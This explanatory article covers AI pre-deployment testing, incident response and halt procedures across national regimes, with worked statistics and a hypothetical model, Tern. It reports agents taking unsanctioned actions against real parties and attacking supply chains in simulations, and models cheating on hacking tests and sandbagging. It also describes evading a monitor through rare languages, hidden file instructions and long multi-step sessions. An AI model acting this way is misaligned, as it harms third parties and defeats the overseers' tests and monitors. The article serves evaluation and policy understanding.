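# Pre-deployment testing, incident response and halt procedures as shared elements of national AI safety regimes

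## The three measures and how they fit together

Governments use pre-deployment testing, incident response and halt procedures to try to limit severe harm from the most capable AI models. Testers check a model for dangerous abilities and weak protections before the public can use it. Incident response means limiting damage, finding the cause and warning others after something has gone wrong. Halting a model means stopping its training, release or operation, wholly or in part. Some countries and US states have put parts of these measures into law, while elsewhere they rest on voluntary agreements with companies.

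### Models and the people who handle them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines the class as covering models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so an unchanged model can drop out of the class as newer models surpass it. Lawmakers want something they can measure beforehand, and often choose the amount of computation used in training. South Korea's rules combine capability and social impact with a reference point of roughly 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes.

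Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and their developers cannot recall the copies.

Deployment means making a model available outside the developer. Internal use, where the developer's own staff use the model for real work, comes before deployment and sometimes replaces it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks now emerge earlier, during development. Testing timed to the public launch is too late to address those earlier risks.

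Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the models and can usually see problems best because they hold the logs. Regulators write and enforce rules. Outside evaluators, such as the research non-profit METR, test models they did not build.

An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI. The UK government launched its own in November 2023, and its paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described it as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. Now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), it is more an adviser than a regulator. Its staff wrote in October 2026 that they were not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

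The American counterpart is a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its agreements and reports up to the summer of 2026 use the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since been renamed CAISSI, following President Trump's preference for "Super Intelligence" over "AI". Its tasks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include signing voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also has the task, unusual for a testing body, of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI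 National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

Institutes from nine countries and the European Union compare methods in a network founded in 2024, which includes Kenya but not China. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and in 2026 they completed their first joint guide for outside evaluators, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes.

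### What goes in and what comes out

A tester starts with the model, a list of feared abilities and, ideally, a threshold. A threshold is a level of capability or computation, set in advance, at which stricter duties or safeguards apply. Safeguards limit what a model will do or who can use it, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use or checking who its customers are. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers find out whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail or misbehave, to find its weaknesses before someone else does. NIST notes that developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, since refusals would hide what the model can do. Testing produces scores, examples of failure and a basis for deciding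 whether to release the model, to whom, and under what conditions.

Incident response begins with a signal, such as an alert from monitoring software, a customer's complaint, or the discovery that someone has copied the weights. Responders first work on containment, which means limiting the incident's spread while they are still investigating its cause. If the work goes well, they finish with an explanation, a repair and warnings to the people who need them. Some of those warnings are compulsory. A reportable incident is an event that a rule requires a developer or operator to report, and each law has its own name and definition for it. According to GCSP's summary, California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", which include theft of weights and some losses of control. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For dangers that cross borders, two governments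 can set up an incident channel, an agreed line for warning each other.

A halt requires a person with the authority to order it and a technical means of carrying it out. A company can suspend one customer, switch off a feature, withdraw the model entirely or stop a training run partway through. A halt provides time to fix a problem but doesn't fix it. With an open-weight model, it may not provide even that time, because the developer doesn't control the downloaded copies.

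The three measures depend on one another. Developers use test results to set conditions for release, and responders use them to decide what to watch for afterwards. But tests miss some problems. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that nobody could exhaustively test complex algorithms, so developers had to act swiftly when problems occurred, both before and after release, the news site Rappler reported. Testers can then use each incident report to improve their tests. A halt gives engineers time to make the repair and testers time to check it, and without that check nobody has good grounds for ending the halt.

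### One model's path

Suppose a company finishes training a model, Tern, in early March and stores its weights on guarded servers. The engineers are impatient to use Tern for their own programming, but company rules forbid internal use before a first round of dangerous-capability evaluations, which takes four days. The evaluations show that Tern would give someone planning a poisoning little help beyond what a textbook offers. But on a replica of a small firm's network, it breaks in on six attempts out of ten, above the company's threshold of five.

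Crossing the threshold brings conditions but does not end the project. Engineers confine internal use to a sealed network and build a monitor that blocks requests resembling attacks on other people's computers. The sales staff agree to offer the strongest security functions only to customers whose identity they have checked. An AI safety institute then tests two versions of Tern for three weeks, one with the safeguards and one without. Its red team gets past the monitor twice, once by writing in a rare language and once by hiding instructions in a file. The engineers fix both weaknesses, the testers try again and fail, and Tern goes on sale in May. The company's on-call team also receives the test report, with a note to watch for long sessions that scan unfamiliar addresses.

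Seven weeks later the alarm goes off at night for that pattern. A customer has set up an agent, a program in which the model acts by itself over many steps, to check the customer's own systems. The agent has strayed onto a supplier's servers and is trying passwords. The engineer on call suspends the account, saves the logs and wakes the manager who has authority to go further. By morning the team has found four more accounts with the same pattern but cannot explain any of them. The manager orders a partial halt: Tern can still answer questions but loses access to the internet and other software. The company warns the supplier and notifies the regulator. Nobody has lost any data, so this is a near miss, but the law in Tern's country requires unauthorised intrusions to be reported even if they do no damage.

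The monitor failed because it judged each request separately, and an agent that spreads an intrusion over two hundred small steps never makes a request that looks bad on its own. The original tests missed this because all their sessions were short. Engineers rebuild the monitor to read whole sessions. Testers write a long-session test, confirm that the old monitor fails it and the new one passes, and rerun the earlier tests to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. After nineteen days the company restores the missing functions to a twentieth of its customers, and a week later to the rest. It keeps the long-session test for the next model.

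If the company had published Tern's weights in May, it would not have been monitoring the model's use, so the same intrusion could have happened without raising an alarm. The manager also could not have switched the model off.

Something similar happened in 2026, except that the organisation that had to stop was the tester. During a routine cyber evaluation by the AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI declared an incident and ended the tests after detecting the activity. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it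 designs the tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most of the work could resume. Testing dangerous abilities is itself dangerous, so testers need an incident procedure and a means of stopping as much as developers do.

### From pledges to law

Governments took up the three measures at different times and with different partners. On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and affirmed that its developers bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They set out no procedure for responding to incidents or stopping a model.

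A smaller group met the next day, and ten countries, the EU and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) backed the statement in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They accepted that developers and governments should assess new models before and after deployment. Governments took on a role in seeing that outsiders do some of the testing, and planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used, when they could do so safely. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that companies should not be left to "mark their own homework". Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, had signed the declaration on the Wednesday, but China was absent on the Thursday and did not join the testing agreement, Rappler reported. China had therefore endorsed developers' duty to test for safety without joining the agreement for governments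 to take part in the testing.

Even among those who did join, three of four major developers had yet to give the UK institute the agreed pre-release access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

A second summit, held by South Korea and the UK in May 2024, introduced halting. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates among them. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to assess its models before deployment and to publish thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If it could not bring the risk below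 its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. This promise is strong, but it is weakened because the company chooses the threshold and judges whether its own model has crossed it. The signatories promised much less on incidents, agreeing only to work toward sharing information and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

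The ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing agreement also issued the governments' own paper at that summit, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). A Chinese company had joined the Seoul process on testing and halting, but the Chinese government was again absent from the narrower group.

In 2025 and 2026, several governments moved from pledges to requirements. According to GCSP's survey, by July 2026 California required developers to report critical safety incidents, New York's RAISE Act required such reports within about 72 hours, and the EU's AI Act placed obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. South Korea had also passed a law, and Chinese frameworks called for testing and rapid reporting of serious incidents.

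The US federal government has instead chosen voluntary review. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rejected mandatory licensing. The White House settled the scheme, which focuses on hacking ability, in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, judged that it formalised self-regulation. The administration had also asked American developers not to share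 unreleased models with AISI. It dropped that request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Europe, South Korea and some American states are turning to law, but the US federal government still relies on developers' consent, even though most of the leading developers are based in the US.

These developments have led to the claim that testing, incident response and halting are the minimum governments can agree on, because a handful of AI disasters would hurt all of them at once. The GCSP commentary makes a version of this argument for testing and incident reporting, but not for halting.

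## How a model is tested before release

Whether testing belongs in such a minimum depends on how much testers can learn in the few weeks before a release. They can learn a good deal about what a model can do, but much less about what it can't. A model that takes over a replica of a company's network clearly has the ability, but one that fails may lack the skill, or its testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or too few tries. Much of a tester's work is ruling out those other explanations.

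### From a feared harm to a set of tasks

Testers start by choosing a harm and working out who might cause it and how. "AI could assist hackers" is too vague to test, but a tester can check whether a model given access to part of a small firm's network can take over the rest by itself. Testers learn little about harms they didn't choose. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the institute published in December 2025 after testing more than 30 systems, covers hacking, chemistry and biology, and the skills a model would need to copy itself or evade human control, while the American pre-release scheme concentrates on hacking.

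Testers cannot try a model out on a real hospital to see what happens, so they build substitute tests. The cheapest are sets of questions. AISI wrote two private sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. For a harder test, its staff ask the model for a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and mark it out of ten. A mark below five means that something essential is missing. They also checked in a laboratory that a selection of the protocols was workable, since a protocol might otherwise get a high mark just for being written convincingly.

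Testers use capture-the-flag exercises to assess a model's hacking ability. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Each exercise tests only one or two skills, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. Its range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

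An uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model and with only the internet. AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus, and those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, about one in three of the model group would have. Of all the test designs, this one comes closest to measuring what governments want to know about biological weapons, but it needs volunteers, supervision and time. Its methods are also unsettled, as the American centre released draft guidance for public comment only on 24 November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

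All these designs test what a model is able to do. AISI also tests whether a model would do harm unprompted. In September 2026 it found that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, meaning tampering with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Testers need to set a threshold before they run any tests. Developers usually define theirs in terms of harm, such as "significant help to a novice", so testers must decide what score counts as significant help. If they decide after seeing the results, they will be tempted to change the threshold to suit them. For a similar reason, CAISI commits in advance to a set of benchmarks (standard collections of tasks), so that it can't pick the ones that make a model look good or bad. The American threshold for hacking is classified. According to the Federation of American Scientists'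 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Secrecy makes the test harder to train for, but it also means the public can't check the threshold.

### Drawing out the model's best performance

A model that answers questions in a chat window may do far more when it can run commands, search the web and keep notes. Testers provide those tools through a scaffold, the software that surrounds the model, and adjust it until the score stops rising or they run out of time. They call this elicitation. AISI staff once spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold for hacking tasks. The model's score rose by almost ten percentage points, and it needed only about 13% as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, to reach a 25%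 success rate. The wording of the instructions also affects the score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives mathematics scores obtained with a prompt supplied by the Chinese developer, and they were 5 to 10% lower without it.

Repeated attempts matter for a reason that simple probability makes plain. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so

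P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts (p = 2%), an attacker who makes 50 attempts (k = 50) has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who stops after ten attempts, the number AISI normally uses for each task, has only an 18% chance of seeing a success.

How much this helps a real attacker depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone trying to crack a stolen file at home can keep trying after each failure, but a bank's security team may notice an attacker's third attempt and block the next forty-seven. The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt worked, which is easy with a password but hard with a recipe for a poison.

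Testers also have to decide how long each attempt may run. AISI and the security company Irregular observed in March 2026 that limits on steps, tokens or money once made little difference because older models got stuck early, but newer models keep going. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, describes tests with increasing token budgets, in which about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

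The token budget has a large effect on headline figures. AISI summarises hacking ability as a time horizon, which is how long an expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The most capable models in that study had a horizon of roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI now argues that evaluators should report a curve of performance against budget, since a score taken while the curve is still rising is only a lower bound. On a benchmark of health questions, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget, probably because a model can test its code by running it but can't check medical advice that way.

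### Scoring the results against people

A model's score could be alarming or trivial, depending on how well people do on the same test. AISI gave its science questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By late 2025 the best models were beating those averages by up to 60%. AISI grades hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them, from a novice to an expert with at least ten years in the field.

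The comparison is weakest for the longest tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that the institute had timed human experts on just over a third of its narrow hacking tasks and had asked experts to estimate times for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and few people had tried them. Estimates of a model's time horizon depend heavily on those six.

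The testers must then check that the scores reflect the model's abilities. If a model refuses a task, or a tool crashes halfway through, the attempt counts as a failure and the model looks less able than it is. AISI staff checked 6,390 records of test sessions for such faults (*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, 2025).

Scores can also be too high, because a model may find the answer online or try to get it from the testing software instead of using the skill being tested. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model the institute checked had sometimes tried to break the rules of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When asked afterwards,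 the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, so AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score. They say that, to the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated their published results.

### Testing the safeguards

Capability tests show what someone could do with a model if its protections failed. To find out how easily the protections fail, testers need the version that the public will use, with its filters on. CAISI therefore tested the capabilities of models such as GPT-5.5 with their outer filters off, and tested their safeguards with the filters on. It left in place the refusals that developers train into the models themselves, so its capability scores may be a little low.

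Red teamers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The most serious are universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so it compares safeguards by how much effort they take to break. With one leading model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known trick for getting biological information. With another, released six months later, the same task took more than seven hours and required a new attack. But some recent models could still be broken with basic tricks, and protection was often much stronger against biological misuse than against other kinds. Across the models AISI compared, general ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack, so a more capable model is not necessarily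 better protected.

What if the red team finds nothing? Suppose it makes n independent attempts and all of them fail. If the safeguard's true failure rate were q, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 such trials, the bound is 1%. For a service with a million uses a day, a tester therefore couldn't rule out 10,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million trials without a failure.

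The 1% applies only to the kind of request used in the 300 trials. If those were all harmful requests, and one use in a thousand is harmful, a million uses a day would include a thousand harmful requests, of which up to ten might get through. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble later use. That is reasonable for accidents but much less so for attackers, who share a trick once somebody finds one that works. The failure rate for anyone who knows the trick may then be close to 100%, whatever the trials showed.

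### What governments have found and published

The final step is to write a usable finding. A developer needs to know what to fix before release, and a hospital's security staff need to know what kind of attack to expect. Both need to know which version was tested, under what conditions, and how sure the testers are. Some of this information is never made public. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's findings also go to AI companies, national security partners and other governments.

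AISI's pre-deployment test of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a public example of such a finding. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. In ten attempts at the 32-step range "The Last Ones", each with a budget of 100 million tokens, it took over the whole network three times, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

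AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The range had no human defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended target. The institute did not announce a pass or a fail. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, which they could do whatever the developer decided.

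Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). This is enough to show that the model has the ability, which was the main question, but ten attempts are too few to rank two similar models.

The American centre has published mostly on Chinese models. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it used nine benchmarks in five subjects. Two of them were not public, which matters because a model may have met public test questions during training. To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations in which each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of success is

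pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. It scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 at 800. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 would be expected to solve it about 7% of the time. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested about two. Differences of that size are a good reason to have someone other than the developer choose the tests.

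CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, is more detailed and easier to use. The percentage scores below come from that report.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser component) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (capture-the-flag) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
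| PortBench (rewriting software, not public) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |

The four models' scores differ clearly on the hacking tests. On the science and mathematics tests, all four score near the top, so those scores are almost no help in judging which is more capable.

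In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten longer tasks that asked it to build working attacks without saying why. A buyer who had seen only the first result might have thought the model safe to connect to a company's systems. CAISI staff also pointed out that anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards, so the resistance they measured is the most that a misuser would face.

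In the same month, the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took over "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks that involved attacking a browser component, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. By the formula above, no successes in 41 tasks is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, assuming the tasks are a fair sample of real weaknesses. The testers called their results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

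### Access, time, staff and money

How thoroughly an evaluator can test a model depends on its access. AISI uses models through the developers' servers, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. It often can't fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples), although an attacker who had stolen the weights could. In its work on cheating, AISI noted that it didn't have full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Evaluators have fuller access to open-weight models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on servers it controlled and repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that it had set the model up correctly.

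The published tests took days or weeks. UK AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3 seven days after its release and four days before its weights were due to be published. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is dated 22 days after Z.ai made the model available for download, too late to affect that decision. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American scheme's 30-day window comes before the developer first releases a model to selected "trusted partners".

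The two countries' testing bodies differ in staffing. AISI already had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), that the American centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The same story, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), says that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre published its draft on uplift studies sixteen days after the AP report, but guidance on method does not replace test results, which would be less useful if readers suspected that politicians had seen them first.

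Money seems to be the smallest obstacle to testing, since skilled people and time with the model are harder to come by. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a high-quality set of pre-deployment evaluations would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of the $191 million that Google was thought to have spent training its Gemini model. Wilson called this a rough calculation, and it is now out of date because longer tasks use far more computation. According to AISI, a model uses millions of tokens on work that would take an expert an hour, and billions on work that would take a week. Even so, ten attempts at a range with 100 million tokens each would cost at most about $3,500 at DeepSeek V4's highest listed price. The leading American models are more expensive and a full evaluation includes many more tasks, but it would have to cost hundreds of times Wilson's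 estimate to rival the cost of training.

### Why a pass proves little

A short test window limits nearly everything that makes a negative result believable. AISI staff spent two weeks improving one scaffold for hacking alone, which would use up about half of the American 30 days. Checking transcripts by hand is also slow. AISI warns that if developers release models faster, evaluators may not have time for the checks that a high-confidence result needs. It adds that rule-breaking by GPT-5.6 Sol significantly affected an evaluation by METR, the non-profit tester.

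A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, could hide a dangerous ability. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for it in 2025 and found no reasoning about doing badly on purpose, although in a few cases models recognised that they were being evaluated and acted differently. Models can sandbag when researchers instruct them to, and AISI's detection methods became less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. There is no good evidence that sandbagging has spoiled a government test, but no current method would reliably catch it.

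The model that testers examine may also differ from the one people end up using. Soon after AISI published its Mythos Preview results, it received a newer version of the same model. AISI found that this version took over "The Last Ones" in six attempts out of ten, up from three. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. But the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower" three times, which no model had done before, and that is much less likely to be luck. Anyone who read only the April report would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name.

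Users can also add to a model's abilities without the developer changing anything. AISI reported that on a standard software engineering test in late 2024, agents combining the strongest model with the best scaffold built by outsiders scored almost 40% higher than the best model with a basic scaffold. Falling prices have a similar effect on an unchanged model, since computing that most criminals can't afford at one point may be affordable later the same year.

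Finally, tasks become less informative as models improve. By May 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest narrow hacking tasks on every attempt, even with a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens. When a model scores 100%, testers can't tell how far its ability exceeds what the test requires, or whether its successor is more dangerous. A perfect score can therefore understate a model's ability. The ranges produce the opposite error because they have no defenders, which makes models look more threatening than they would be against a well-run security team. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

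### What evaluators do about it

Evaluators know all this and have published most of it themselves. AISI is building new ranges with active defences, and in its later work it runs models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define the smallest budget at which a failure would be informative, by checking whether a model can still do more when given a larger one. To use limited computation more efficiently, AISI has released a tool called optstop, which continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they have settled. NIST has produced a document on the statistics of evaluation and another on practices and challenges after release.

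Testing after release overcomes some unavoidable limits of pre-release testing. Testers can examine each new version, try tools that didn't exist at launch and take longer than any pre-release window allows. If they find a problem in a closed model, the developer can still add a safeguard or restrict access, but with an open-weight model they can do little more than warn potential victims.

Whether or not a model passes, defenders can also learn from pre-release tests that their time to prepare for a new ability has begun. Safeguards on the most capable models can hold back misuse for a while, and AISI calls the interval before an ability becomes cheap and widely available an "adaptation buffer". This interval may be short. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.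 Mythos Preview became the first model to take over "The Last Ones" in April, and by 23 July Kimi K3 had done it too, with its weights due for public download that month.

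## Who can require a test, and what a bad result leads to

Neither AISI nor CAISI can keep a model off the market. Both test what developers agree to show them, and the developer decides what to do about the findings. Laws in the EU, South Korea, California and New York require developers to assess their own models. Chinese law requires companies to assess chatbots and similar services and register them with the authorities before offering them to the public, which comes close to official approval.

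Stricter laws have not led to more thorough tests. Government specialists run some of the most thorough tests of what models know about hacking and biology under voluntary agreements, often with the models' safeguards turned off. Where the law requires testing, developers mostly do it themselves, and China's official check mainly covers what a chatbot tells its users.

| Arrangement | Models | Who tests | Risks | When and how long | After a bad result |
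|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary:** US Executive Order 14409 | Closed models that the National Security Agency designates | Federal agencies | Hacking | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The order sets no consequence |
| **Voluntary:** CAISI agreements | Models from five US developers | CAISI, with other agencies | National security, including hacking | Before and after release, no published period | The developer decides |
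| **Voluntary:** UK | Models that developers agree to share | AISI | Hacking, biology, chemistry, loss of control | By agreement | The developer decides |
| **Developer's duty:** EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Developer, often with outside evaluators | "Systemic" risks, four of them named in a code | Before release and afterwards, no fixed period | Developer must reduce the risk; Commission can require changes or withdrawal |
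| **Developer's duty:** California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on large companies | Developer | Catastrophic harm | Before release, plus regular summaries on internal use | No automatic ban; penalties for breaking the company's own published rules |
| **Developer's duty:** South Korea | 10²⁶ operations, plus capability and impact | Developer | Safety risks, with no closed list | Throughout the model's life | Ministry can order a correction |
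| **Official filing:** China | Public services that could influence opinion | Provider, then the regulator | Mainly content, discrimination and users' rights | Before public launch, no fixed period | No filing, no lawful launch |

### The American order and the unpublished framework

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order (No. 14409) that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials, with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose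 together.

A high score brings a model into the scheme, but the order sets no further score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and it does not require developers to make repairs. Instead, it gives defenders time. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse, which companies may join voluntarily, to find software flaws and distribute repairs. Officials must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Giving defenders time makes sense for hacking, because engineers can often repair a flaw before attackers find it. It would help much less with a model that could guide someone in making a pathogen, and the order's testing provisions do not cover biology.

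The draft order had asked for up to 90 days. Industry representatives objected that this would slow their releases, and the signed order cut the period to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

The order also specifies that nothing in its testing section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. But the disclaimer applies only to the testing section, so officials can still use other powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public use. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thought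 the NSA had misjudged a model could not rely on the order to challenge the decision.

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and the White House says the work was finished on 1 August. Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended briefings three days later. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. Models under review must be kept in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office leads it.

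Open-weight models are outside the framework. The order doesn't make that distinction, so the framework's designers must have added it. They also wrote that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. An unnamed source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's good graces, and that China doesn't care about that. But the exclusion also covers American companies that publish their weights. Review before release would matter most for their models, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

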